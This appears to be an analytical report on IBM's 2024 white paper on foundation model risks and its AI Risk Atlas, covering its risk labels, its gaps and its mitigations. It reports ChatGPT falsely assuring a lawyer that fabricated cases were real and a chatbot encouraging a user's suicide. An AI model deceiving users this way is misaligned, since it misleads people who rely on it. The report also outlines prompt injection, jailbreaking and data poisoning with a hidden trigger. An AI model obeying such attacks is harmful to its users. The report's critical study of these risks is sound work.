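# IBM's 2023 paper "Foundation models: Opportunities, risks and mitigations" and the AI Risk Atlas

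## Why IBM's AI Ethics Board wrote the paper, 2019 to 2023

*Foundation models: Opportunities, risks and mitigations* (2024) is a 28-page white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. The Board lists the risks of foundation models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and marks each risk as traditional, amplified or new. It illustrates many of them with cases from the press and recommends ways to reduce them.

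The paper's list of risks grew into the AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue that is now part of IBM's governance software. IBM still refers users of its open-source risk tools to the paper for a fuller account of the categories. Research publications also cite it, including *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025).

### What IBM means by a foundation model

IBM defines a foundation model as "an AI model that can be adapted to a ...". The Board adds that such models are typically large and generative, meaning that they produce text, images or other content, and that they usually learn from unlabelled data by self-supervision. In labelled data, a person has marked each item with the right answer, such as the word "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Self-supervision works without these labels. The training software hides part of the data, the model predicts the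 missing part, and the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions.

Parameter counts had risen steeply by the time IBM wrote its paper. *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), by a working group of the US National AI Advisory Committee, puts the largest pre-trained model of 2019 at 340 million parameters and the leading models of 2022 at around 500 billion.

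Four terms recur throughout IBM's list, illustrated here with a model that summarises draft laws. In *training*, a developer runs a huge amount of text through the model until it has picked up the general patterns of language. In *tuning*, a parliamentary library trains the finished model a little further on a small set of bills paired with good summaries. The *prompt* is a clerk's request for a one-page summary, with a new bill pasted in. *Inference* is the model's production of that summary. Problems can arise at each point. The training text may include private letters, the library's sample summaries may be slanted, the clerk may paste in a confidential draft, and the summary may contain a clause that is not in the bill.

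The Board's example uses images rather than language. IBM Research built models that learned what concrete surfaces and runways generally look like. Engineers can tune these models to detect cracks, using fewer labelled pictures than they would need to build a model from scratch.

### The Board

IBM founded the AI Ethics Board in 2019, but its work on AI ethics began earlier. In a review for the Board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) writes that it appointed a global leader for AI ethics in 2015, co-founded the industry coalition Partnership on AI in 2016 and announced its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018. IBM adds that there were generally no regulations specific to AI in 2019, and that the European Union did not propose its AI Act until 2021.

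Much of the Board's work is reviewing proposed uses of AI. Each IBM business unit has employees called "AI Ethics Focal Points", who review its proposals first. They ask what type of data went into the technology, where it will run, who will use it, and whether someone could later use it for an unintended harmful purpose. They handle the risks they can themselves and forward other projects to the Board. The review ends with conditions or technical limits for the particular use. A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the Board.

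This is self-regulation, with company staff at every level. The anniversary review describes the procedure in some detail but does not give the number of projects the Board has changed or refused, so outsiders cannot tell from it how strict the process is.

IBM renamed the Board the Responsible Technology Board sometime after November 2024, when the anniversary review still used the old name, but no exact date was found. IBM says the Board's mission now covers emerging technologies such as quantum computing as well as AI.

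### What the earlier tools did not cover

IBM had worked on AI risks for years before generative models became popular. From 2018 on, it released open-source toolkits, including AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 and Adversarial Robustness 360, and in 2020 it donated these three to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions IBM's work on privacy and uncertainty, which, like the toolkits, began with older, non-generative models.

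The older tools fell short when a model wrote text instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model has two possible answers, so a tester can count the approvals in each group of applicants and compare the rates. If the model writes the letter to the applicant instead, the tester has no fixed set of answers to count. The letter may be condescending to some applicants or give a made-up reason for refusal, and a second run on the same file may produce a different letter.

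Bagehorn and colleagues attribute the new risks to the large amount of training data, the growing complexity of the models, and their non-determinism, or variation from run to run. The writer Calum Chace reports Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, as saying that developers of earlier systems curated their data sets more heavily, so they could at least try to keep bias down. She contrasts this with generative models, which take in as much of the internet as their developers can collect.

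The first problems that researchers and the public noticed included hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact), badly curated training data, and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, people were identifying risks faster than anyone could develop ways to measure or understand them, and the Board wrote its paper in response.

That account is plausible, but insiders wrote it after the event. Three of its twenty authors, Michael Hind, David Piorkowski and Kush Varshney, had worked on the 2023 paper. The paper filled only part of the gap. It gave people in different departments common names for the risks, which they needed before they could agree on what to test, but it contains no new measurements.

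### Forerunners

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani, Drew Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, provided such an inventory before IBM did. It is a much larger work with a similar title, and it introduced the term "foundation model". The Stanford definition, which the National AI Advisory Committee quotes, requires a model to be adaptable and trained on "broad data". IBM's definition also requires adaptability, but treats broad training data as typical, not required.

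The Stanford researchers based their argument about risk on what they called homogenization. Because one model performs well at many tasks, developers have a reason to build many different products on it, and every product inherits its defects. In the example of the draft laws, a bias in the original model would reach the parliamentary library and any hospital or bank that had tuned the same model for its own purposes. The researchers added that nobody yet clearly understood how these models worked or when they failed.

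Others had also listed AI risks. Google DeepMind researchers identified 21 in a study that the National AI Advisory Committee cites. The committee's FAQ, which reflects the state of knowledge on 28 August 2023, includes a question about which risks are new and which amplify existing issues, much the same distinction that IBM's labels make. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, served on the committee, though not in the working group behind the FAQ. The Board turned a discussion already under way into a table that a company could work through, with a label and a reason for concern beside each risk.

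### IBM's commercial and political position in 2023

IBM also had a commercial interest. On 9 May 2023 it unveiled watsonx, a platform for businesses to build and run AI models. The Board describes three parts: watsonx.ai, a studio for working with models; watsonx.data, which stores the data; and watsonx.governance, a toolkit for managing AI responsibly. The paper presents watsonx both as evidence of IBM's investment in trustworthy AI and as part of the remedy for the risks it lists.

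On 16 May, a week after the launch, Montgomery testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. She argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which regulates each use of AI according to its risk rather than regulating the underlying algorithm. Under such rules, a model would face lighter requirements when suggesting films than when sorting job applications. IBM also wants the law to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable, and it opposes a licensing regime for AI.

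Montgomery, Rossi and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab applied the same position to foundation models in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. They acknowledged that these models could pose new risks and amplify old ones, but still considered regulating AI according to risk and context the most effective approach. Among other things, they asked lawmakers to promote transparency and study emerging risks carefully.

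All three also worked on the Board's paper. IBM wants lawmakers to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and a catalogue of separate risks, many of them familiar from earlier AI, suits that position. The entries may still be correct, but IBM's interest is a reason to check each label.

### Authors and readers

The paper names two executive sponsors, Montgomery and Rossi, and 25 members of a Board "workstream", or project group. IBM's other publications give the jobs of some members. Hind and Varshney worked in IBM Research, and New worked in policy. Heather Gentile directed product management for watsonx.governance, the software that later incorporated the paper's list of risks. Betsy Greytok, also a member, now co-chairs the renamed Board with Rossi.

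The Board hopes to help "all stakeholders" who develop, deploy or use foundation models, but it writes mostly for businesses that are considering whether to adopt them. Its executive summary addresses "enterprises", and the table of risks repeatedly lists fines, damaged reputations and disrupted operations. These readers need not be engineers. The Board cites an IBM survey in which the share of non-technical executives among the main champions of AI ethics rose from 15% in 2018 to 80% three years later. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes using the material to teach people about the risks, assess a planned project, and design a system so that problems surface early.

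The paper begins with worries about investment, with the same readers in mind. In a survey of organisations by the IBM Institute for Business Value, the company's research unit, the leading concerns about generative AI were cybersecurity (57%), privacy (51%) and accuracy (47%). The Board presents these concerns as barriers to investment, and adds that many organisations already planned to raise their spending on AI ethics by at least 40% over three years. The percentages measure potential customers' concerns rather than how often problems occurred, and the paper does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

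### The five benefits

Before it turns to risks, the Board makes a case for the technology under five headings.

- **Complex tasks.** A model from IBM and NASA, the US space agency, turns satellite data into maps of floods and other changes to the landscape. MoLFormer-XL, another IBM model, infers the structure of molecules and helps to predict their properties; IBM and the drug company Moderna were exploring its use for mRNA medicines.
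- **Productivity.** Generative models can take over routine work. The example is IBM's Watson Code Assistant, which recommends code to programmers.
- **Quicker time to value.** Unlabelled data are easier to obtain in bulk, and a business can use the finished model directly or tune it with a small labelled set.
- **Diverse types of data.** Developers can train the models on text, images or audio, and apply them to tables, time series, geospatial data or mixtures.
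- **Amortised expenses.** A foundation model costs far more to train than a traditional one, but much less to apply to each further task.

The economic argument depends mostly on the last of these. The National AI Advisory Committee estimated that training a large model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which few companies would spend to automate one task. Adapting a model that someone else has paid for could make automation worthwhile. But because the saving comes from many users sharing one model, they also share its defects, which is the Stanford point about homogenization.

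The Board offers no measurements for any of the five benefits. Its named examples are all IBM products or partnerships, and several were still plans. For example, IBM had not yet offered the NASA model to clients in preview. The list is a reasonable description of what the models might do for a business, but readers cannot use it to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks in the table that follows.

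### Which edition is which

The current English text is dated February 2024, and IBM (2024) announced the paper on 22 February. The copyright line reads "2023, 2024", which suggests an earlier version, yet IBM still calls the document "the first version" in the introduction. No copy of a 2023 original has been found, so this report can't give its month or list all the changes.

Some of the revisions are still visible. One example describes the US ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices, which dates from February 2024 and so cannot have been in a 2023 text. Two others describe events from the second half of December 2023, the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and a British ruling that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The British case follows an older American one and begins "As per the latest article", as if an editor had added it to a finished entry. The list of risks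 probably changed less, because IBM Research (2024), in slides dated 17 January, already linked to an online atlas of 44 harms.

The date "February 2023" at the foot of the pages in IBM's Spanish edition, *Modelos fundacionales*, is a misprint, so this edition is not the missing original. The imprint gives February 2024, and the text mentions watsonx, which IBM did not unveil until May 2023. The Japanese edition, IBM's *基盤モデル* (2024), adds a sentence that is not in the English, explaining that sorting the risks is useful because mitigations that help to some extent already exist for the traditional and amplified ones.

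## The risks the paper lists and how it sorts them

The 2024 edition of the paper lists 49 risks and sorts them in two ways, one of which is by how new they are. Traditional risks already existed in earlier forms of AI. Amplified risks are also familiar, but foundation models make them worse, mostly because these models generate content. New risks arise from foundation models themselves and their generative abilities.

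The Board also sorts the risks by where they arise. Input risks come from what people feed into a model, including training data, tuning data and prompts. Output risks come from what the model produces. The remaining category, "challenges", covers problems of governance, law and society. The Board gives no totals for these categories.

| Place | Traditional | Amplified | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
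| Input | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Challenges | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 23 | 49 |

Six of the eight traditional risks concern input, while 12 of the 17 output risks are new. This is roughly what one would expect, since earlier AI systems also learned from data, with the same problems of privacy and sabotage, but few of them generated text or images. These proportions depend on how the Board divided the subjects, and the totals do not measure danger. The Board gives three entries to laws on moving, using and collecting data, and only one to using a model with the sole intention of harming people.

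### How an entry works

Every entry has a short definition, an answer to "Why is this a concern?" and a novelty label. The paper groups related entries under categories such as fairness or privacy. In a separate part of the paper, the Board gives examples for 28 of the 49 risks, mostly from the press.

One risk in the robustness group is data poisoning, which the Board defines as an attack in which an adversary or malicious insider puts corrupted, false or misleading samples into the training or tuning data. The model may then become sensitive to a pattern the attacker chose and produce the output the attacker wants. In the parliamentary library described earlier, someone with access to the sample summaries could add a few that make gambling bills look harmless. The tuned model might then play down gambling bills but summarise other bills normally, so the library would have little reason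 to suspect a problem. The Board adds that a business could face legal consequences, disrupted operations and damage to its reputation. It labels the risk traditional and gives no example.

### Input: data and prompts

Fourteen of the 19 input risks concern training and tuning, including data bias, which the Board labels amplified. The example for this risk, a 2022 *Forbes* article about AI in healthcare, describes two problems. Some data sets contain few patients from minority groups, so a model can learn little about them. Others accurately record care that was already unequal, and a model that learns from them may reproduce the inequality. Collecting data on more patients would help with the first problem, but more records of unequal care would not fix the second.

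The entry on data privacy rights illustrates what "amplified" means. European law lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. The organisation can find and delete a record in a customer database, but a trained model has no such record, and IBM notes that a removal request could force a company to retrain the model, which is expensive. People also struggle to find out whether a model used their data. According to research from the Australian institute Data61, which the Board cites, they can only inspect the original training data or prompt the model. Developers may keep the data secret, and guardrails, the controls that limit a model's answers, may block the prompt.

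The only new training risk is what the Board calls downstream-based retraining, which means using undesirable output from applications built on a model as training data. Without human checks, mistakes in the output become part of the data, and the next version of the model may make more of them. If the parliamentary library used the model's summaries as samples for the next round of tuning, and those summaries tended to omit penalties, the model would learn to omit them too. The Board's example is "model collapse", the deterioration of language models that learn from AI-written text on the web. This example is broader than the definition, since that text may come from any model.

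The other five input risks arise at inference, and four of them are new because they depend on prompts. People may paste in personal information, intellectual property or confidential data, which the provider might store or reuse for training. The Board cites a Samsung employee who accidentally leaked internal source code to ChatGPT.

Prompt-based attacks are also new, and the Board lists four kinds. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to force unexpected output, for example by hiding the instruction "leave out clause 9" in a bill that a clerk will paste into the prompt. Prompt leaking extracts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Jailbreaking gets past the model's guardrails, and prompt priming steers the model toward output that fits the prompt. In the Board's example, from July 2023, researchers found text they could add to a prompt to make models give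 biased, false and toxic answers. They developed the method on open-source systems and were surprised when it also worked on closed ones.

In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters the data sent to a trained model so that it gives a wrong result. Such attacks existed before prompts did, and the Board labels them an amplified risk.

### Output: hallucination and misplaced trust

Output risks include toxic content, copyright infringement and insecure code. Several involve misuse, such as spreading disinformation, imitating people without their consent, or hiding that AI produced something. As an example of the last, the Board cites an online emotional support service that used the language model GPT-3 to write or improve replies to around 4,000 people without telling them.

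Hallucination is one of the new output risks. The Board's example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to supplement his research for an aviation injury claim. He filed a brief in a US federal court that cited cases and quotations ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were fake, and it replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. He did not check, and the court sanctioned him.

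At least two entries apply here. The invented cases are hallucinations, and so is ChatGPT's assurance that they were real. IBM warns that false output can mislead users and end up in whatever they produce next, as happened with the brief. But hallucination alone would not have led to sanctions, because the lawyer would have lost only some time if he had looked for the cases in either database. He also trusted ChatGPT too much, which belongs under over/under reliance, an amplified risk. (Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, such as ignoring a model's correct warning about a filing deadline.) The Board notes that misplaced trust does more harm when the decision is more important.

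The Board files the case under hallucination and gives no example for over-reliance. A company that read only the hallucination entry might try to improve its model and do nothing about employees who trust the output too much. IBM has since linked the two risks on the Atlas page for hallucination, which Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce. The page includes overreliance as a related risk from a list by OWASP, a software security foundation.

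The two problems also occur together in the example for harmful code. Stanford researchers found that programmers using AI assistants tended to put more bugs into their code, yet believed it was more secure.

### Challenges: law and society

The legal accountability risk is that it can be hard to determine who is responsible for a foundation model. One company may build the model, another tune it and a third put it into a product, and the National AI Advisory Committee points out that others can also modify an open-source model. If a hospital's version of such a model gives bad advice, a regulator may not know whom to ask. The Board labels this risk new and adds that companies using a model with no clear owner may have trouble complying with future AI laws.

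Human exploitation, an amplified risk, covers hidden "ghost work" on training data, unfair pay, inadequate working conditions and a lack of health care, including mental health care. Although foundation models learn mostly from unlabelled data, people still have to find and manage that data, and some of them label it. The Board cites a *TIME* investigation of workers at an outsourcing firm who identified toxic content for OpenAI. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour and, according to *TIME*, suffered mental scars from graphic descriptions of violence and abuse.

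Other entries on society cover jobs, education, cultural diversity, human agency and the environment. They are short and contain no figures, even where estimates existed. The Board mentions carbon emissions and cooling water in general terms in the entry on the environment. The National AI Advisory Committee cites an estimate by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 121 American households use in a year.

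### Inconsistent labels and examples

The Board defines its three labels but does not explain how it assigned them. It labels data bias "amplified", output bias "new", and decision bias "traditional". Decision bias means an unfair advantage for one group in decisions based on a model.

The paper classes biased data as an amplified risk and biased output as a new one, which is odd because biased output often comes from biased data. The distinction has some basis, since unfair hiring software is an old problem, while the example for output bias is Lensa AI, an app that turned some users' photographs into sexualised and racialised avatars. But the National AI Advisory Committee counted bias and stereotyping among the existing problems of AI, which foundation models could amplify.

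IBM defines decision bias in two ways. In the table of risks, people make the decisions using a model's output, while in the table of examples the model makes them. The example is commercial software that misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, which fits only the second definition. A company would retrain its staff to address the first kind of bias and its model to address the second.

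Some overlapping entries also have different labels. The paper labels spreading disinformation as new, but it labels "impact on human agency", which the Board defines as misinformation and disinformation generated by foundation models, as amplified. It also labels unreliable attribution of sources, an output risk, as new and source attribution, a challenge, as amplified, although both concern the difficulty of tracing output to its origins.

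Natesan Ramamurthy (2024), of IBM Research, comes closest to giving a rule for sorting the risks. *Foundation Models and their Use in Software Systems* separates risks that are the same as in traditional data science from those that are entirely new. In this account, the old risks occur when language models do classical tasks such as prediction, and they have well-defined metrics and defences. The new risks occur in generative tasks and don't yet have well-defined metrics or defences. Natesan Ramamurthy classes evasion attacks and lack of explainability as old, whereas the Board calls them amplified, but part of the disagreement is that Natesan Ramamurthy has no middle category.

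A rule like this would at least let readers check the labels, but it would make each label depend on the available tools as well as the risk itself. Hallucination would no longer meet the second condition for being new once researchers had good tests for it, even if models hallucinated just as often.

A risk labeled "traditional" is not necessarily under control, though a sentence IBM added to its Japanese edition comes close to suggesting that it is. Data poisoning is a counterexample. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) refers to research in which poisoning attacks took relatively few resources whatever the size of the model, so size offers little protection. A poisoned foundation model can also pass the defect on to every product built on it. For both reasons, there is a good case for calling the risk "amplified".

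Sorting risks by cause would avoid some of these disputes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at MIT, includes a classification by who or what causes a risk, whether it is intentional and when it occurs. This would separate data poisoning, which is deliberate, from data bias, which is usually accidental. People could still disagree about a risk's cause, but the subject of their disagreement would be clear.

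Some of the press examples also show a different harm from the one in the risk's definition. For exposing personal information, defined as a model revealing personal data in its output, IBM cites a bug in ChatGPT that showed users the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers. That bug was in the service around the model. For toxicity, defined as a person using a model to generate hateful or obscene content, the Board cites a Belgian man who died by suicide after a chatbot had encouraged him to end his life. The entries on toxic output or dangerous advice fit that case much better.

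### No ranking

The Board does not estimate how likely or severe any of the risks is. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that a list of risks without a way to test for them is useful but functions as a glossary. They show how to test for one risk that is also on IBM's list, the leakage of personal data.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers put an email address into the model's context and then tried to make the model reveal it. The model never revealed the address when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, but did so in 51% of trials with one example and 84% with three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues place disclosure rates of 60% or more in their most severe band. For personal data memorised in training, that band starts at 30%, because the user did not supply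 the data and doesn't know that the model holds it. The Board covers both situations in a single entry, with no test or threshold for either. Eticas does audits for clients and keeps most of its thresholds private, so it has an interest in this argument, but the example is a good one.

In IBM's defence, the list was meant to give businesses a shared vocabulary, and a single ranking could mislead them. David Piorkowski, Michael Hind and two IBM colleagues argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that which risks matter depends mainly on how a model is used. An error rate that may do little harm in summaries of film reviews could be serious in summaries of legal contracts. Hallucination may not matter at all when a model is used to brainstorm for creative writing.

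This is a good reason not to publish one ranking for everybody. But the four researchers also concede that lists of risks offer little or no guidance on which entries apply to a particular use, so a company still has to work that out itself. The defence doesn't help with the labels either, because a shared vocabulary depends on people using the words the same way.

The entries give businesses more help in working out what they themselves could lose. Thirty-three of the 49 reasons for concern mention fines or damage to reputation. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, exaggerates when he comments on downes.ca that such consequences seem to be the only way a corporation knows something is wrong. The entry on dangerous advice deals only with the person who receives it, and most of the entries on society are about workers, students or the public. But Downes has a point about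 the entry on dangerous use, which covers deliberately harming people. The Board's reason for concern in that entry mentions only the fines, reputational harm, disruption and other legal consequences that businesses could face, and not the victims.

A company that judges risks by its own losses may overlook harm to people who cannot sue or embarrass it. This is a wider problem in business. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI risks that 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledged in public documents with the judgements of 272 experts. It found no correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. The study did not assess IBM's paper, and a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it.

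### What the list leaves out

IBM's list covers misuse by people but has no entry for a model that pursues aims of its own. The entries in its "value alignment" group instead concern badly prepared data, retraining on bad output, hallucination, toxic output and dangerous advice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares risks from research on AI ethics and AI safety, places misinformation and malicious use under ethics, and systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend under safety. By that division, IBM's list belongs mostly to ethics.

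People were already discussing existential risk from AI in 2023. That August, the National AI Advisory Committee addressed it in its FAQ, reporting that some people feared an advanced system might reject human controls, while others thought this unlikely or far off. The committee did not take a side. The Board does not explain why it has no entry on existential risk, though it could have written a similarly cautious one.

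Other companies have paid more attention to such risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers of the most advanced models have published safety frameworks since 2023. Most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and several added sections on misalignment in 2025. IBM's omission was therefore less unusual in early 2024 than it would be now, though it is still common among large companies. Saeri and colleagues found that, of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment.

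The paper also omits economic concentration. The National AI Advisory Committee lists the concern that the benefits of foundation models could go mainly to the few organisations that can afford to build them. IBM sells such models, but there is no evidence that this is why the Board left the subject out.

The argument that risks depend on use is a weaker defence for omitting a risk than for not ranking the risks. A company can decide how much hallucination matters to its product, but nothing in the 2024 list would lead it to consider misaligned behaviour. IBM later extended the Atlas to risks from AI agents.

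## The mitigations the paper recommends

The Board devotes two of the paper's 28 pages to mitigations. IBM describes responsible AI as "sociotechnical", meaning it depends on people and organisations as well as software. It recommends investing in culture, processes and tools together. In the parliamentary library, a filter that cleans the training text would be a tool, and a rule that a lawyer must check every summary would be a process. Culture would affect whether the lawyer felt able to hold back a bad summary on a busy day.

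The Board lists nine measures and names three research methods for reducing bias, but reports no tests of any of them. It also doesn't say which of the 49 risks each measure addresses, although a few descriptions mention a target such as profanity. A company that looks up data poisoning in the table has to work out which measures might help. IBM later addressed this problem with separate software.

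### Data and model

Filtering undesirable data means removing hateful language, biased language and profanity before the model learns from them. Cox (2023), writing for IBM, says the company also screens for licensing restrictions. IBM removes the objectionable data, retrains the model and repeats the process. An IBM director quoted by Sample (2023) in *Granite* says pre-processing reduced the data for the language model Granite.13B from 6.48 terabytes to 2.07. These figures don't show how much of the discarded data was harmful or whether the model behaved better afterwards.

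Later research suggests that filtering training data is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked that knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. Filtering out toxic text did not give lasting protection. Two earlier studies found that safety-tuned models were sometimes easier to attack if their developers had filtered toxic and other harmful content out of the training data. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to resist it. This is a problem for IBM's approach because its filters mainly remove hate and profanity.

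*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still considers it the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from starting safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Some developers now combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, training a separate model on safety principles, and merging what it learned into the final model.

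Domain adaptation, the other technical measure, means training a model for one industry or subject so that its output stays relevant. A model tuned on legislation should produce off-topic text less often, but it can still get a clause wrong, and a mistake in fluent legal language may be harder to notice.

### Factsheets

For transparency reporting, the Board recommends standard factsheets that record a model's data, purpose, uses and potential harms. The idea comes from IBM Research's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), which modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. The library's factsheet might include a list of the bills used for tuning, the share of test summaries that omitted a clause, and a warning against using the model on court rulings.

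The supplier normally does the testing for such a declaration. Arnold and colleagues wanted standard metrics and test conditions because the supplier might choose conditions that make its product look good. The Board recommends standard templates but specifies no metrics.

Two members of the Board's project group had already helped to study how well the method works in practice. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare AI organisation for three months. The method has seven steps:

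1. Ask the factsheet's future readers what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who hold the facts what they can supply.
3. Draft a template.
4. Fill it in as a trial.
5. Have the people who hold the facts fill it in properly.
6. Check the result with readers.
7. Repeat the process for other audiences.

The organisation documented four models and finished the factsheets for two. Piorkowski and colleagues concluded from interviews with 16 people that staff without training in user-centred design could follow the method. They did not study whether the factsheets prevented any harm.

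*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. The average for the 13 companies assessed was about 41. The index measures how much a company discloses about its models and practices, not how safe the models are.

### People and process

The other six measures concern people and organisations. An AI ethics review assesses a project's capabilities, limits and risks, as the Board does within IBM. Ethics by Design is a framework for making ethics part of product development. Human oversight means having people check the output, correct errors and biases, and give feedback on its quality.

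IBM Enterprise Design Thinking is a set of methods for planning a product as a group. IBM says designers set out what users will enter, what data the model needs and how much its output may vary, then use this to find risks. They also consider people the product affects indirectly. In the library's case, these might include members of parliament who vote after reading only the summary.

Team diversity means having people with varied perspectives build and train the system. The Board says this improves accuracy and performance, but cites no evidence. The last measure is hiring IBM Consulting to help with company culture, data governance and tools for inspecting models.

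Most of these descriptions are only one or two sentences long. They omit how often a company should do the work and what result would count as failure.

### Three methods for reducing bias

The three bias methods, FairIJ, Equi-tuning and FairReprogram, all date from 2022. They are meant to make an existing model fairer without the expense of retraining it from scratch.

**FairIJ** identifies the training examples that contribute most to unequal treatment, then estimates what the model would have been like without them. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, tried it on a model that predicts whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. It works in four steps:

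1. Measure the gap between groups on data held back from training. Here the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts a high income.
2. Estimate how much each training example widens or narrows the gap. The formula is −∇M·H⁻¹g, where ∇M is the change in the gap as the parameters change, g is the same for the model's error on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error.
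3. Select the examples that widen the gap most, choosing the number that gives the smallest gap on the held-back data.
4. Add H⁻¹g for each selected example to the model's parameters, which approximates retraining without those examples.

The gap fell from 18 percentage points to 1. But FairIJ requires the training data and access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model usually lacks. The experiments also covered only models that choose between two answers.

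**Equi-tuning** makes a model respond alike to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) starts with lists of paired words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". Given the prompt "The woman worked as a", the method also runs "The man worked as a". It then swaps the gendered words back in the second result and averages the two sets of probabilities for the next word. If "nurse" had a probability of 4% after the first prompt and 1% after the second, it would now have 2.5% after either. For a model M, a prompt x and a set G of swaps, the output is M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(gx), the average over every swap g in G.

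Basu and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and used a second model to rate how favourably the generated texts described each group. The differences shrank for gender, race and sexual orientation. But the method depends on the word lists, so it could miss a group that a prompt identifies only by a person's name or dialect.

**FairReprogram** changes a model's input rather than the model itself. In *Fairness Reprogramming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add the same "fairness trigger" to every input, such as five extra words after a text or a border around a photograph. They train the trigger to keep the model's answers accurate and to stop a second network from guessing a person's group from those answers. One trigger for online comments was "paul long course parish body", which a separate classifier identified as Christian with 98% confidence. Because every comment carried the same strong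 false signal, the model relied less on real signs of a person's group.

In a test of predicting hair colour from photographs of faces, FairReprogram's bias scores on two fairness measures were 10.5% and 36.5% lower than those of a method that retrained the model, and its accuracy was similar. A company can also train a trigger on a substitute model and transfer it to the original model, which would help if it can't access the original's parameters.

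FairIJ and FairReprogram were designed for classification, a task AI systems performed long before foundation models. Only Equi-tuning was tested on generated text, on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was far smaller than the leading models of 2022. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023), replaced Equi-tuning's plain average with learned weights, because a model may handle some versions of an input better than others.

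IBM's later advice to customers, *Techniques for avoiding undesirable output*, last updated in November 2024, is more modest. It acknowledges that bias is difficult to remove from the output of a model trained on biased data. It mentions none of the three methods and suggests changing the prompt, for example by asking for heart attack symptoms common in men and those common in women. Equi-tuning could make this problem worse, because if the user treated the symptoms as neutral words, the model would give them the same probabilities for both sexes. However, Basu and colleagues offer a relaxed version that lets users exempt words.

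### Trying the measures on hallucination

Hallucination is a useful test of the list because it is one of the best-known risks in the paper. The table lists the most each measure could plausibly do about it.

| Measure | Possible effect on hallucination |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes some false text, if the filter looks for it |
| Domain adaptation | Reduces mistakes on subjects covered in tuning |
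| Factsheets | Tell users how often the model made things up in tests |
| Human oversight | Catches false statements before anyone acts on them |
| AI ethics review | Restricts uses in which a false statement would be dangerous |
| Ethics by Design | Makes accuracy checks a routine part of development |
| Design thinking | Prompts a team to add safeguards, such as links to sources |
| Team diversity | Helps a team notice more kinds of error |
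| Consulting | Depends on the advice |

Only filtering and domain adaptation directly change what the model has learned, and neither would solve the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that standard training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. It also describes a model that was asked three times for a date and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

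*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews research that attributes hallucination partly to how models are scored. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores better by guessing. Filtering out bad data would not change that incentive.

IBM's 2024 guidance is more practical than the Board's list. It recommends putting the relevant facts in the prompt, not forcing long answers, reducing the randomness in word choice, and telling the model to say "I don't know" when a document lacks the answer. Only its advice to choose a model trained for the subject clearly overlaps with the nine measures. IBM warns that these techniques reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, so someone still has to check the output.

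### Human review and over-reliance

The Board recommends human review and lists over-reliance as a risk, but it doesn't discuss how one affects the other. A reviewer who trusts the model too much may approve its mistakes, and the company may then trust the output more because a person has checked it.

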